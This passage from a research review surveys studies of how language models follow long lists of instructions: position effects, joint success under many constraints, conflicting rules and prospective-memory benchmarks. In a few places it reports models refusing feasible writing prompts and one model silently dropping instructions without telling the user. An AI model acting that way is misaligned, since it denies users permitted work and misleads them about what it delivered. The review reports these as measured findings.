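Other researchers have looked for position effects with different kinds of instruction, and their results conflict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave five open models questions with up to ten instructions each, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They shuffled the order of the instructions and checked each answer with a program. The best model followed 88% of instructions when it had two and 66% when it had ten. But the researchers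 found no consistent pattern across models when they compared success at each of the ten positions.

IFScale also showed almost no position effect with ten items, but its models made hardly any mistakes at that length. The models in this study failed at least a third of their ten instructions, which is enough failures for a primacy effect to show. But the evidence is weak because the study covers position in one paragraph and gives no figures. Opposite effects in different models would also produce an inconsistent pattern.

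Elder and colleagues found another reason for falling scores, which they call soft conflict. Two instructions are in soft conflict if a model can follow both but only with difficulty, such as "write at least 300 words" and "don't repeat any word". To measure this, they gave a model every pair of instructions from each list separately and counted how often it broke at least one. Longer lists contained more conflict, and models did worse on lists with more of it. Soft conflict may also lower scores in IFScale as the lists grow, since hundreds of words have to fit into one coherent report.

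*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested models with up to 20 constraints. Most models did better on early constraints, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on late ones. In IFScale, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, making more errors on late words when they had 250 or 500 words to include.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises an experiment that may help to explain the disagreement. Researchers asked models to write a text containing between 3 and 20 given words, then repeated the test with the words in different orders. Position mattered for every model, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one Llama model favoured early words, while two other Llama models favoured late ones. If the direction depends on the model, averaging over several models could easily hide the effect.

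The closest test for coding agents concerns configuration files, such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing rules that an agent loads at the start of every session. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) cites a survey of 1,867 code repositories in which these files more than doubled in size over their lifetime. In the paper's own experiments, adding irrelevant rules from real files made models less likely to follow the relevant ones.

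*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared rules at five positions in such a file. It detected no steady rise or fall in adherence through the file, and no advantage for rules near the beginning or end, where earlier work had shown that models are best at finding facts in long documents. Developers therefore have no strong reason to reorder a file, though the study could have missed a small effect.

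### System prompt or user message

A developer can also move a whole list of rules between the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for a conversation, and a user message, which holds a particular request. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested both places by having models write a short essay under lists of 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were in every list. They set the first word, the last sentence, the number of paragraphs and a range for the length, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words.

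At 160 rules, the best place for the list depended on the model. When the list was moved from the system prompt to the user message, the share of rules followed rose 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It fell 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a smaller Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

The Gemini figure needs some caution because the model often returned a fragment of its own rule-checking and no essay when Eliav presented the rules as prose or a table. Those failures may have affected the comparison between the two places. For the other models, the differences are small enough that developers would need to test the model they use.

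Once the list reached 80 rules, no model followed every rule in more than 2% of its essays. This is far below Arize's perfect scores with 500 words, but the tasks differ in two ways. Eliav's figure measures joint success, so an essay fails if it breaks even one rule. The rules also limit one another, since dozens of required words are harder to fit into a short essay of a set length. The models' success on the five rules that never changed collapsed in the same way, which fits the idea of soft conflict.

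### Separating the number of rules from their place

In IFScale, a longer list of required words contains later positions, and it also requires a longer report or leaves less room for each word. Any of these could lower the score. Kutomanov designed a task that varies them separately. The model receives a meaningless text of one-syllable nouns, along with rules such as "lake -> stone". It must replace every "lake" with "stone", apply the other rules in the same way and copy everything else unchanged. Each rule affects a different word, so following one never interferes with following another.

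One example has two rules and a 20-word text in which each of the two target words occurs five times, so the model has ten chances to make a correct replacement. For each chance, a program records the result, the rule's place in the list and the word's place in the text. Shuffling the rules shows how a rule's place in the list affects the results, and adding ordinary words to the text lengthens it without adding rules.

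Kutomanov ran 2,958 of these requests, with up to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, and fitted a statistical model to the 642,430 chances they contained. If *p* is the probability of a correct replacement, the model has this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = A(text length, place in text) + B(density) + C(number of rules) + D(place in list) + *b*

The left side is the log-odds of success. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.9. Density is the share of distinct words in the text that need replacing, and *b* allows for some requests being harder than others. Each of the other terms estimates how much one factor raises or lowers the log-odds while the rest stay the same. Text length and place in the text share a term because the effect of each depends on the other.

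All of the factors had an effect:

- **Number of rules:** each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds by 0.43, which cuts the odds of success by about a third.
- **Place in the list:** the first eight rules did about equally well, but rules 65 to 128 had log-odds about 1.05 lower than the first rule. That would turn a success rate of 95% into one of about 87%.
- **Text length:** at the start of the answer, length made little difference up to about 270 words. After that, each doubling lowered the log-odds by about 1.6.
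- **Density:** with eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly when the text contained only the eight target words. It made nearly all of them when the text contained 64 different words.

The second result is a primacy effect that does not depend on the list getting longer. The model did worst on the last rules, even though they were closest to the text it had to change. The density result shows that the number of rules alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the same eight rules can be easy or hard depending on how often the model has to apply them.

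In about a third of the requests, the model lost its place in the text. It skipped or merged lines, or stopped before the end, and the program marked every replacement after that point as wrong. This happened more often with long, dense texts, but more rules did not make it more likely once Kutomanov accounted for length and density. The success rate also counts omissions and failed attempts the same way, so the model scores zero whether it leaves "lake" unchanged or replaces it with the wrong word.

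Kutomanov combines the effects into a single figure, the instruction capacity, which is about 37 to 38 rules at 95% success for short texts with few replacements. It falls to 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing. The calculation adds up the penalties for all the rules in the list and finds the point at which their total would bring the log-odds down to the 95% level. The figure is therefore not the length of list at which the model gets each rule right 95% of the time. According to the fitted curves, the penalty for the 37th rule in a list of 37 is only about 2.8 of the 13.8 units of log-odds available, so that rule's own success rate would be far above 95%.

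The experiment tested only GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. The test cost about $6, whereas Kutomanov estimates that the same measurements on GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $9,500. There is no reason to assume that newer models have the same limits, or even that they follow late rules less reliably than early ones.

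## Satisfying every requirement at once: the Constraint Saturation Evaluation

A user who asks for eight things usually wants all eight. Suppose a model satisfies each of *k* requirements with probability *p*, and success on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of satisfying all of them is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*ᵏ. This is the product rule, and it gives these figures for joint success:

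| Success on each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

When a job has 20 requirements, raising the success rate on each one from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of jobs that are completely right.

The rule assumes that failures are independent and that *p* stays the same as the list grows. If failures always occurred together, a model that satisfied each requirement 95% of the time would also satisfy the whole list 95% of the time, however long it was. If each requirement gets harder to satisfy as others are added, joint success falls faster than the table shows.

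### How the evaluation works

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested both assumptions with the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt asks for a short text that satisfies between 1 and 12 requirements. One example asks for an essay about renewable energy that meets four requirements: it must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

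A program builds the prompts from 36 types of requirement, ranging from avoiding a particular word to solving a logic puzzle. It draws requirements at random, rejects combinations it detects as impossible, fills in details such as the number of words, and shuffles the order. Other programs check each requirement in the answer, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. Fifteen models answered about 4,500 prompts each, which produced 369,753 checks.

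With 12 requirements, the filter rejected about 98% of the sets drawn, so the longest lists contain fewer of the requirement types that clash with others. The filter may also have let some impossible prompts through, because the paper's list of blocked pairs does not include the pair "state the word count in digits" and "use no digits". One such gap would not explain the results, because any particular pair appears in only about 4% of random lists of eight.

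### Results for 1 to 12 requirements

Per-requirement success fell smoothly as the lists grew. Averaged over all models, it followed this formula closely:

per-requirement success = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added requirement therefore cut the rate of satisfying every requirement at once to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to results for lists of one to eight requirements, and it predicted the results for lists of nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

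With eight requirements, models satisfied each one 40.7% of the time but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of answers. By 11 requirements, they satisfied all of them in less than 2% of answers. The table shows how often seven of the models satisfied each requirement, and the number of requirements at which they first satisfied all of them in less than half of answers.

| Model | 1 requirement | 8 | 12 | Joint success below half at |
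|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |

Of the other eight models, seven fell below half at two requirements, and Kimi K2.6 was below half with only one.

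The ranking is less reliable than the overall decline. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning, but Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384. The higher limit moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did better in a later run with a higher limit, falling below half at five requirements instead of three. Some apparent failures to handle many requirements are therefore answers that ran out of tokens. The test also did not include GPT-6 Astra, so current models may be able to handle more requirements.

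### Why joint success was higher than the product rule predicts

If every model had satisfied each requirement independently 40.7% of the time, it would have satisfied all eight requirements about 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). The observed rate, 5.7%, is about 75 times as high.

Part of the explanation is that 40.7% is an average over models and types of requirement whose rates differ widely, and raising an average to the eighth power gives a different answer from averaging the eighth powers. GPT-5.5's rate of 80.2% gives 17% when raised to the eighth power, while Kimi K2.6's 14.7% gives almost zero. Averaging the eighth powers for all 15 models gives about 1.5%, nearly all of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

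Much of the remaining gap probably comes from answers that fail most of their requirements at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts they failed. A refusal can fail most of the list, which lowers per-requirement success a lot but counts as only one failed answer in the joint score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar problem with formatting. It marked its final answer as instructed in only 47% of responses, and in the rest the program scored the reasoning along with the essay.

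GPT-5.5 also met all the requirements more often than it would have if it missed each one independently. When given six requirements, it met 85.8% of them on average, which under independence would mean meeting all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time.

### Whether failures come together

To measure independence directly, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures for each of 601 pairs of requirements. The correlation is 0 if failing one requirement doesn't change the chance of failing the other, and 1 if the two always fail together. The mean was only 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

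The most correlated pairs of requirement types depend on the same feature of the text. An acrostic that spells DREAM with the first letters of its sentences needs five sentences, so a model that writes six will fail both the acrostic and a requirement for exactly five sentences. The correlation between those two types was 0.501.

These low figures are consistent with the whole-answer failures described above. Vasileva calculated each correlation separately for each model and then took the median, so a few models that often refuse would have little effect on the result.

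Requirements became harder to satisfy when there were more of them, with per-requirement success falling from about 71% with one requirement to 40.7% with eight. The product rule alone cannot explain this fall, because it uses the per-requirement rate as an input. Vasileva concludes from the weak correlations that failures simply accumulate and that requirements do not interfere with one another. The second conclusion is too strong, because the correlations measure only whether two requirements fail in the same answers, not whether adding one makes the other harder.

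Failures can be far from independent in other tasks. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva asked models to select items from computer-generated scenes under up to eight requirements. The correlation was 0.89, apparently because a model that misread the scene got several requirements wrong at once. The same could easily happen in coding work. If the agent in the shop example misunderstood which country `shipping_cost` needs, that one mistake could make the checkout page, the invoice and the test all wrong.

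### Order and type of requirement

A requirement's position in the list made almost no difference to its chance of being satisfied. The absolute correlation between the two averaged 0.029 across lists of two to 12 requirements. Early requirements were satisfied slightly more often at some list lengths, and late ones at others. This agrees with the IFScale results for short lists.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found a larger effect when they sorted requirements by difficulty. With seven requirements in one prompt, putting the hardest first raised per-requirement success by about 7 points for a small Llama 3 model and 5 for a small Qwen model. When they gave the requirements one at a time over a conversation, the gain reached about 25 points for two Llama models. The models tested were older and mostly small, which may explain the difference from Vasileva's result. The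 gain also varied by type of requirement. In the single prompt, the small Llama model's success at writing in the required language rose from 28% to 67%, while its success on length requirements barely changed.

In Vasileva's test, the type of requirement mattered much more than its position. Success rates fell about twice as fast for requirements about the structure of the text as for requirements about particular words and letters. One of the worst affected was a rule that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. Models satisfied it 86% of the time when it was the only requirement, but 30% across all list lengths. For a rule to avoid a particular word, the figures were 98% and 90%.

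Vasileva's explanation is that some requirements need attention throughout the answer. A model can include a required word once and move on, but to avoid repeating any word, it has to compare each new word with all the earlier ones. Success on the no-repetition rule fell especially fast as other requirements were added.

### Near misses and omissions

In many of these failures, the model tried to meet the requirement but fell short. The programs gave partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so a 48-word text scored about 0.96 when the prompt asked for 50 words. On the rule against repeated words, models earned 78.6% in partial credit but passed only 28.4% of the time. On the rule to include certain words, partial credit and the pass rate differed by about two percentage points.

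However, a model can earn partial credit without trying to follow a rule. Someone who had never seen a rule against words longer than eight letters would still earn a high partial score, because most of the words in their essay would be short. Vasileva treats the gap as a sign that models understand a requirement but cannot keep to it. That is too generous for rules that ordinary writing almost satisfies by accident.

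The reasoning text is better evidence. One prompt required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected mistakes it noticed. Its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs were off by one word. This is plainly a failed attempt. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing three sentences, adding a fourth and then repeating the first three in reverse order. Nothing in the prompt banned that, but a user would probably have preferred Claude's answer.

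Vasileva also classified 5,267 failures to avoid a forbidden letter. In about three-quarters of them, the model gave an answer and the letter appeared in the answer itself. In another 19%, the model refused and used the letter in its explanation. Refusals made up about 90% of these failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, but almost none for the Llama models.

### Planning, self-correction and retries

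Vasileva tried three ways to raise the number of requirements that a model could handle, each on three models.

Telling the models to plan before writing did not help. Compared with a prompt of equal length without the planning step, the limit moved in different directions for different models and fell for the strongest one. Two of the models followed the planning instruction every time, so their results cannot be explained by a failure to plan.

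**Self-correction.** The model received its own answer and a request to check and revise it. Joint success rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Where self-correction helped, the model could handle one or two more requirements before joint success fell below half.

**Retries.** The model wrote five answers, and the prompt counted as a success if any of them satisfied every requirement. This also raised the number of requirements the model could satisfy at once by one or two. A model with a 20% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in five independent tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, whereas independent tries would have gained 51 to 54. The five answers were nearly always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

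Retries also help only if something can pick out the successful answer. A program could do that in this evaluation, but nobody has a program that checks whether a page of documentation is correct.

The planning result applies to short texts that a model writes in one go. It does not show whether a to-do list helps an agent that can update it during hours of work.

### Why a long word list is easier

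GPT-5.5 failed more than half of Vasileva's prompts with seven requirements, but it handled thousands of words when Arize repeated the test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues.

As with Eliav's essays, scoring joint success is stricter, and the requirements limit one another. A model can place listed words one at a time, but a requirement for exactly 50 words applies to the whole text. If the model adds a missing word at the end, it has to delete another, and that deletion might break a rule about sentence length.

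The shop request is closer to a word list, since most of its items concern separate files. The agent can write the changelog line without undoing its work on the invoice generator. The exception is the requirement to leave `legacy_rates.py` alone, which applies throughout the run. The limit of about six requirements therefore does not directly apply to a coding request with eight items.

### Predicting joint success from the length of the list

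The product rule works much better in *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025). Its ManyIFEval benchmark adds between one and ten compatible instructions, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, to each of 216 writing tasks. Programs check the results. The tasks stay the same as instructions are added, so harder tasks cannot explain the decline in performance.

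With ten instructions, the results were close to what the product rule gives:

| Model | Per-requirement success | That rate to the tenth power | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% | 21% |

The rule failed when the researchers used success rates from single-instruction prompts. For prompts with ten instructions, its predictions of joint success were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to two points when they used rates measured with nine other instructions in the prompt. This matches the decline in Vasileva's data, where requirements were also harder to satisfy alongside others.

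Harada and colleagues also fitted an even simpler curve, which predicts joint success from the number of instructions alone, and it worked about as well. When they fitted it to lists of up to nine instructions, it predicted the result for ten with an average error of three points. Fitting it to lists of up to five raised the error to 15 points, so developers can't safely extrapolate from short lists.

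*大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (2025), an earlier Japanese paper by the same researchers, suggested why the product rule fits. The researchers had removed instructions that contradict each other, and only a few of the remaining ones matter at any moment. For example, a model writing a program can deal with the licence notice at the top, then think about the length of variable names only when it creates a variable.

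The second benchmark, StyleMBPP, adds up to six style rules to 500 small Python problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% when there were five others. The share of programs that passed their tests barely changed. In the earlier paper, it fell from 76% with no style rules to 72% with six. A developer who looked only at the test results would not have noticed that the model was no longer following the style rules.

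Harada and colleagues also checked how a judge model would have scored the ManyIFEval answers:

| Instructions | Joint success by program | Joint success by GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

In both rows, the judge must have accepted at least 56% of the answers that had failed. The inflation grows as the list gets longer because there are more failed answers to accept. A study that uses such a judge could therefore miss most of the decline it is meant to measure.

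### Instructions that conflict

Vasileva and Harada's team tried to exclude contradictory requirements, but real requests can contain them. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) randomly combined up to 20 instructions from a set of 22 without checking whether a model could follow them all. On requests for advice, the success rate per instruction was about 96% with one instruction. With 20, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

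Fifteen of the 231 possible pairs were logically impossible, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. Nine of the 15 involved JSON, a strict data format that can't be combined with headings or ordinary bullet points. In any list of 20 instructions, at least two to four have to fail, depending on which two are left out, so the best possible score is between 80% and 90%. The impossible pairs therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

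In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and replied in JSON, as one of them required. It gave no warning that it had not followed four others, which called for a summary line, a section of assumptions, a short title and lowercase text. Anand and Chattaraj attribute all four failures to JSON, but they list only the first two requirements as incompatible with it. The model could have met the other two, because JSON text can be all lowercase and a first line with only a bracket would count as a short title.

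About 12% of the possible pairs of requirements also failed together more often than their separate success rates predicted. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always met the requirement for exactly five bullet points or for a section of assumptions when given either one alone, but never met both together. Vasileva's correlations could not rule out this kind of interference. It does not explain the differences between models, though, since GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs and the lowest score.

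Vasileva's deliberately impossible prompts show which requirement models give up. When a prompt banned a letter but also required words containing it, models included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. But when a prompt banned digits and also asked for numbers in digits, models usually obeyed the ban. Models therefore do not always favour instructions to include something over instructions to avoid it.

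Anand and Chattaraj also tested a remedy in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the list once, grouping related instructions, merging overlapping ones and stating which should take priority in a conflict. On lists of eight to 20 instructions, this raised per-requirement success by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, the change was −1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Reordering the list without rewriting it barely helped the two weaker models. The rewritten prompt also ended with a reminder to verify every item, which may account for some of the gain.

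No rewrite can make an answer both shorter than 50 words and longer than 150. Anand and Chattaraj propose that a later version should detect conflicting instructions, remove the less important one and tell the user which one it removed.

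## Requirements that fall due later: two prospective memory experiments

The changelog line in the shop request is a deferred requirement, so an agent needs something like prospective memory to write it after finishing the other work. Two experiments published in 2026 adapted the concept of prospective memory to language models. In one, models had to follow a formatting rule while doing a second task, and in the other, agents went through a simulated week of errands and appointments.

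### A formatting rule and a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Avni Mittal started with 90 prompts from IFEval, a public test in which a program checks whether an answer follows a formatting rule. There were six prompts for each of 15 types of rule. One asked for an article in capital letters, and another for a rap song that ended with a specified word. Mittal then added a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Three models answered more than 8,000 prompts in all.

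The main prompt had three parts:

1. The original request, including its formatting rule.
2. A sentence asking the model to complete something else as well.
3. The second task.

The table shows how often each model followed the rule.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
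| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Scores were lower with every added task than without one. The paper's abstract gives the falls as 2 to 21%, but in its results table they range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek and Llama both scored higher with three arithmetic problems than with one, so more arithmetic did not always do more harm. The largest fall, for o4-mini with five problems, could be due to chance, because the margin of error on that score runs from 54% to 80%.

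### Rules due at the end of the answer

Mittal concludes that compliance falls most, by up to 50 percentage points, for rules due at the end of an answer. When the prompt included one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with a set phrase fell by 50 points. For the other two models it fell by 17 points, or one prompt in six. The only other 50-point fall was Llama's, on a rule to write the answer in JSON, which applies to the whole answer. The evidence that compliance falls most for end-of-answer rules therefore comes largely from one model and six prompts. Postscripts are also due at the end. In a later part of the experiment, with up to five rules per prompt, DeepSeek always wrote the postscript, Llama did so 98.6% of the time, and o4-mini did so 77.8% of the time.

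Another problem is that the program can mark a rule as broken when the model did not drop it, as happened with the rap song. The prompt told the model to end the song with "Peace!" and add no words after it, then asked for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, so the program marked the rule as broken. Many users would have accepted that answer, because the instruction was about the song and the model had clearly acted on it.

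Most of the failures that Mittal examined were like this. In 187 answers, a model completed the added task but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In 44, the required ending appeared in the middle of the answer. In another 125, the model applied the rule to only part of the answer. In one of these, the model rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, and then used commas in the arithmetic. Only 18 answers lacked a required element or had the wrong length. The experiment therefore shows mainly that models struggle to keep following a rule across two tasks, and gives much less evidence that they forget a last step.

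Mittal's experiment does help with one question left over from the shop example. The changelog line there came last in both the prompt and the work, so either position could explain a miss. Mittal's prompts stated the rule before the added task, so a primacy effect, which favors earlier instructions, can't explain why a model missed a required ending.

Prohibitions held up best. No model got worse at avoiding listed words, and only DeepSeek got worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every word, whereas a closing phrase has only one right moment. An example in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) is consistent with this, since the influence of a request for a postscript was concentrated on the two tokens that begin it. Models may have avoided the listed words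 simply because an ordinary answer often wouldn't contain them. However, Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that over long conversations three of four models increasingly broke prohibitions while still including required items.

### What the reminder changed

Mittal also tried a second prompt, which had four parts:

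1. A heading in capitals announcing an important formatting instruction, followed by the rule.
2. A request for help with a task.
3. The task.
4. A closing reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above.

With this prompt, all three models followed the rule 90 to 100% of the time, whichever task they had. That was usually better than their scores with no added task.

But this prompt also leaves out the original writing request. The model no longer has to write an article before solving an arithmetic problem, so its answers are about half as long (with one problem, they average 317 tokens instead of 624). It is also clear which part of the answer the rule covers. Mittal did not test the heading and the closing reminder separately, so the simpler task could explain much of the recovery, and the heading and reminder little of it.

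A smaller test compared prompts with and without the closing reminder, using one to five rules and up to three arithmetic problems. The reminder raised average joint success by only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, and in some combinations the models did worse with it. Each combination had only ten prompts, so those results are unreliable. The small gain fits the human experiments by Guynn and colleagues, in which the best reminders named both the event and the action. Mittal's reminder named neither, and the paper suggests trying a separate reminder for each rule.

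Following a formatting rule also made the models less accurate at the task itself. In the abstract, o4-mini's arithmetic score falls from 93% to 27%, but the first figure is for one problem and the second is for three. With one problem in both conditions, its score fell from 93.3% to 85.9%. In the same comparison, DeepSeek lost 3.4 points and Llama lost 11.1. On multiple-choice questions, the three models lost between 5.7 and 9.8 points.

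All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

### One step in a simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) is based on Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps and has 81 scored tasks to carry out. At each step it reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities to move the day along, and may also choose actions from a numbered menu that mixes real tasks with decoys.

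Some tasks are due when a cue appears in the scene, and others at a set time. The agent can't see the time unless it asks. It also has to check email, a parcel tracker and eight other sources, which sometimes contain the only sign that a task is due. Users cancel or reschedule some tasks.

In one step, the agent is making breakfast. The menu includes taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form, picking up a hold, grabbing a grocery bag and cleaning a mug. The due set is the set of actions the agent should take now. Here it contains only the antibiotic, which the agent has to take at breakfast. Three possible responses show how the scoring works:

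- The agent takes the antibiotic and nothing else, which is correct.
- It chooses no action from the menu, which is a miss.
- It takes the antibiotic and also finishes the intake form, which is one correct action and one false alarm.

The F1 score combines these counts over the whole week:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + false alarms + misses)

Suppose the agent takes the antibiotic but also finishes the form when it shouldn't. At a later step, three tasks are due and it does two of them. That makes three correct actions, one false alarm and one miss, so its F1 is 6/8, or 75%. An agent that never acts scores zero, while one that chooses everything on the menu misses nothing but has false alarms that lower its score.

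In PM-Bench, an agent completes an action just by choosing it, so it can't attempt a task and do it badly. This makes PM-Bench a cleaner measure of omission than most coding benchmarks, although some tasks it counts as missed were done late.

### To-do ledgers and periodic reminders

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4, in eight set-ups. The to-do ledger was a list of pending tasks that the agent rewrote at every step. The periodic reminders suggested sources to check but did not identify which tasks were due. In one set-up the agent could switch the reminders on or off, and in two others they came automatically. In the last three set-ups, three subagents suggested look-ups and due tasks, and either an orchestrator made the final choice or the suggestions counted as votes.

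| Set-up | Average F1 | Due tasks caught | False alarms | Look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 55% | 199 | 106 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 55% | 134 | 118 |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 61% | 178 | 130 |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 58% | 422 | 172 |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 61% | 489 | 203 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 45.2% | 42% | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 48% | 655 | 1,661 |
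| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 35% | 279 | 1,661 |

The last two columns are totals for all eight models. The share of due tasks caught is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the pooled F1 score, the false alarms and the 648 tasks due across eight runs.

The best result in the abstract, 65.1%, is the average of all eight models with optional reminders, though the abstract attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest of any model in any set-up.

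Even the average depends heavily on one model. Optional reminders lifted Qwen3-8B from 42.0% to 71.9%, far above the two larger Qwen3 models, which scored about 50% or less. Without Qwen3-8B, the plain agent averages 62.6%, optional reminders 64.1% and the to-do ledger 65.0%, which puts the ledger first. Each model went through the same week only once in each set-up, so gaps this small are weak evidence of which set-up is better.

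The ledger raised the scores of six of the eight models. Mistral Small gained 10.8 points, while Mistral Large lost 8.6. On average, agents with a ledger caught no more due tasks than plain agents, but they raised a third fewer false alarms. The prompt limited the ledger to five items, though, and a typical day had at least eight tasks, so a longer list might have helped more.

Liu and Gabriel conclude that set-ups that catch more due tasks often also act when nothing is due. Reminders every 30 minutes, for example, raised the share of tasks caught from 55% to 61% but more than doubled the false alarms. Majority voting caught 67.7% of the tasks that depended on the clock, more than any other set-up, but also produced the most false alarms. However, agents with optional reminders caught as many tasks as those with reminders every 30 minutes, with fewer than half the false alarms.

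Some tasks were hard in every set-up. When the only sign that a task was due came from a source other than the clock, no single-agent set-up caught more than 15.8% of these tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library notices. In another, it responded to the immediate situation but left out a task from an earlier day that was due at the same step.

### Storing the trigger outside the model

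Later systems have improved on these scores by having a program track pending tasks. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, store each task as a record with a trigger, an action and a status. Code compares clock times and removes finished tasks, while the model judges whether an event matches a trigger. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench from 67.7% to 82.9%. Of the seven tasks carried over from an earlier day, the model missed four without the records and none with them.

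Ordinary memory systems, which retrieve notes that resemble the current situation, did not have this effect. All six that Zhao and Wu tried made DeepSeek-Chat worse. In an example from *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to phone an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems prompted the call too early because a related event had come up, and one proposed the call again after the user had cancelled it.

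Bei and colleagues' own system also separates remembering a task from deciding whether it is due. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 76%. The model caught 70% of tasks on time instead of 43%, while its false alarms fell by more than half. Some of the gain may come from the feedback the system received on its mistakes after each simulated day. Both teams also tested on the same published week, so their methods may suit that week better than a new one.

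### How far the human account applies

The request stays in a model's input word for word, which protects the model against forgetting what the task was. This apparent advantage over people addresses the less common problem. People also often remember what they meant to do, and nearly all the memory failures that Dismukes's pilots reported were failures to act on an intention.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of memory in the same conversations. A user might mention early on that a cello is in the boot of a taxi, and say much later that they have arrived. GPT-4o could still answer a direct question about such a fact at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens, but its rate of warning the user without being asked fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

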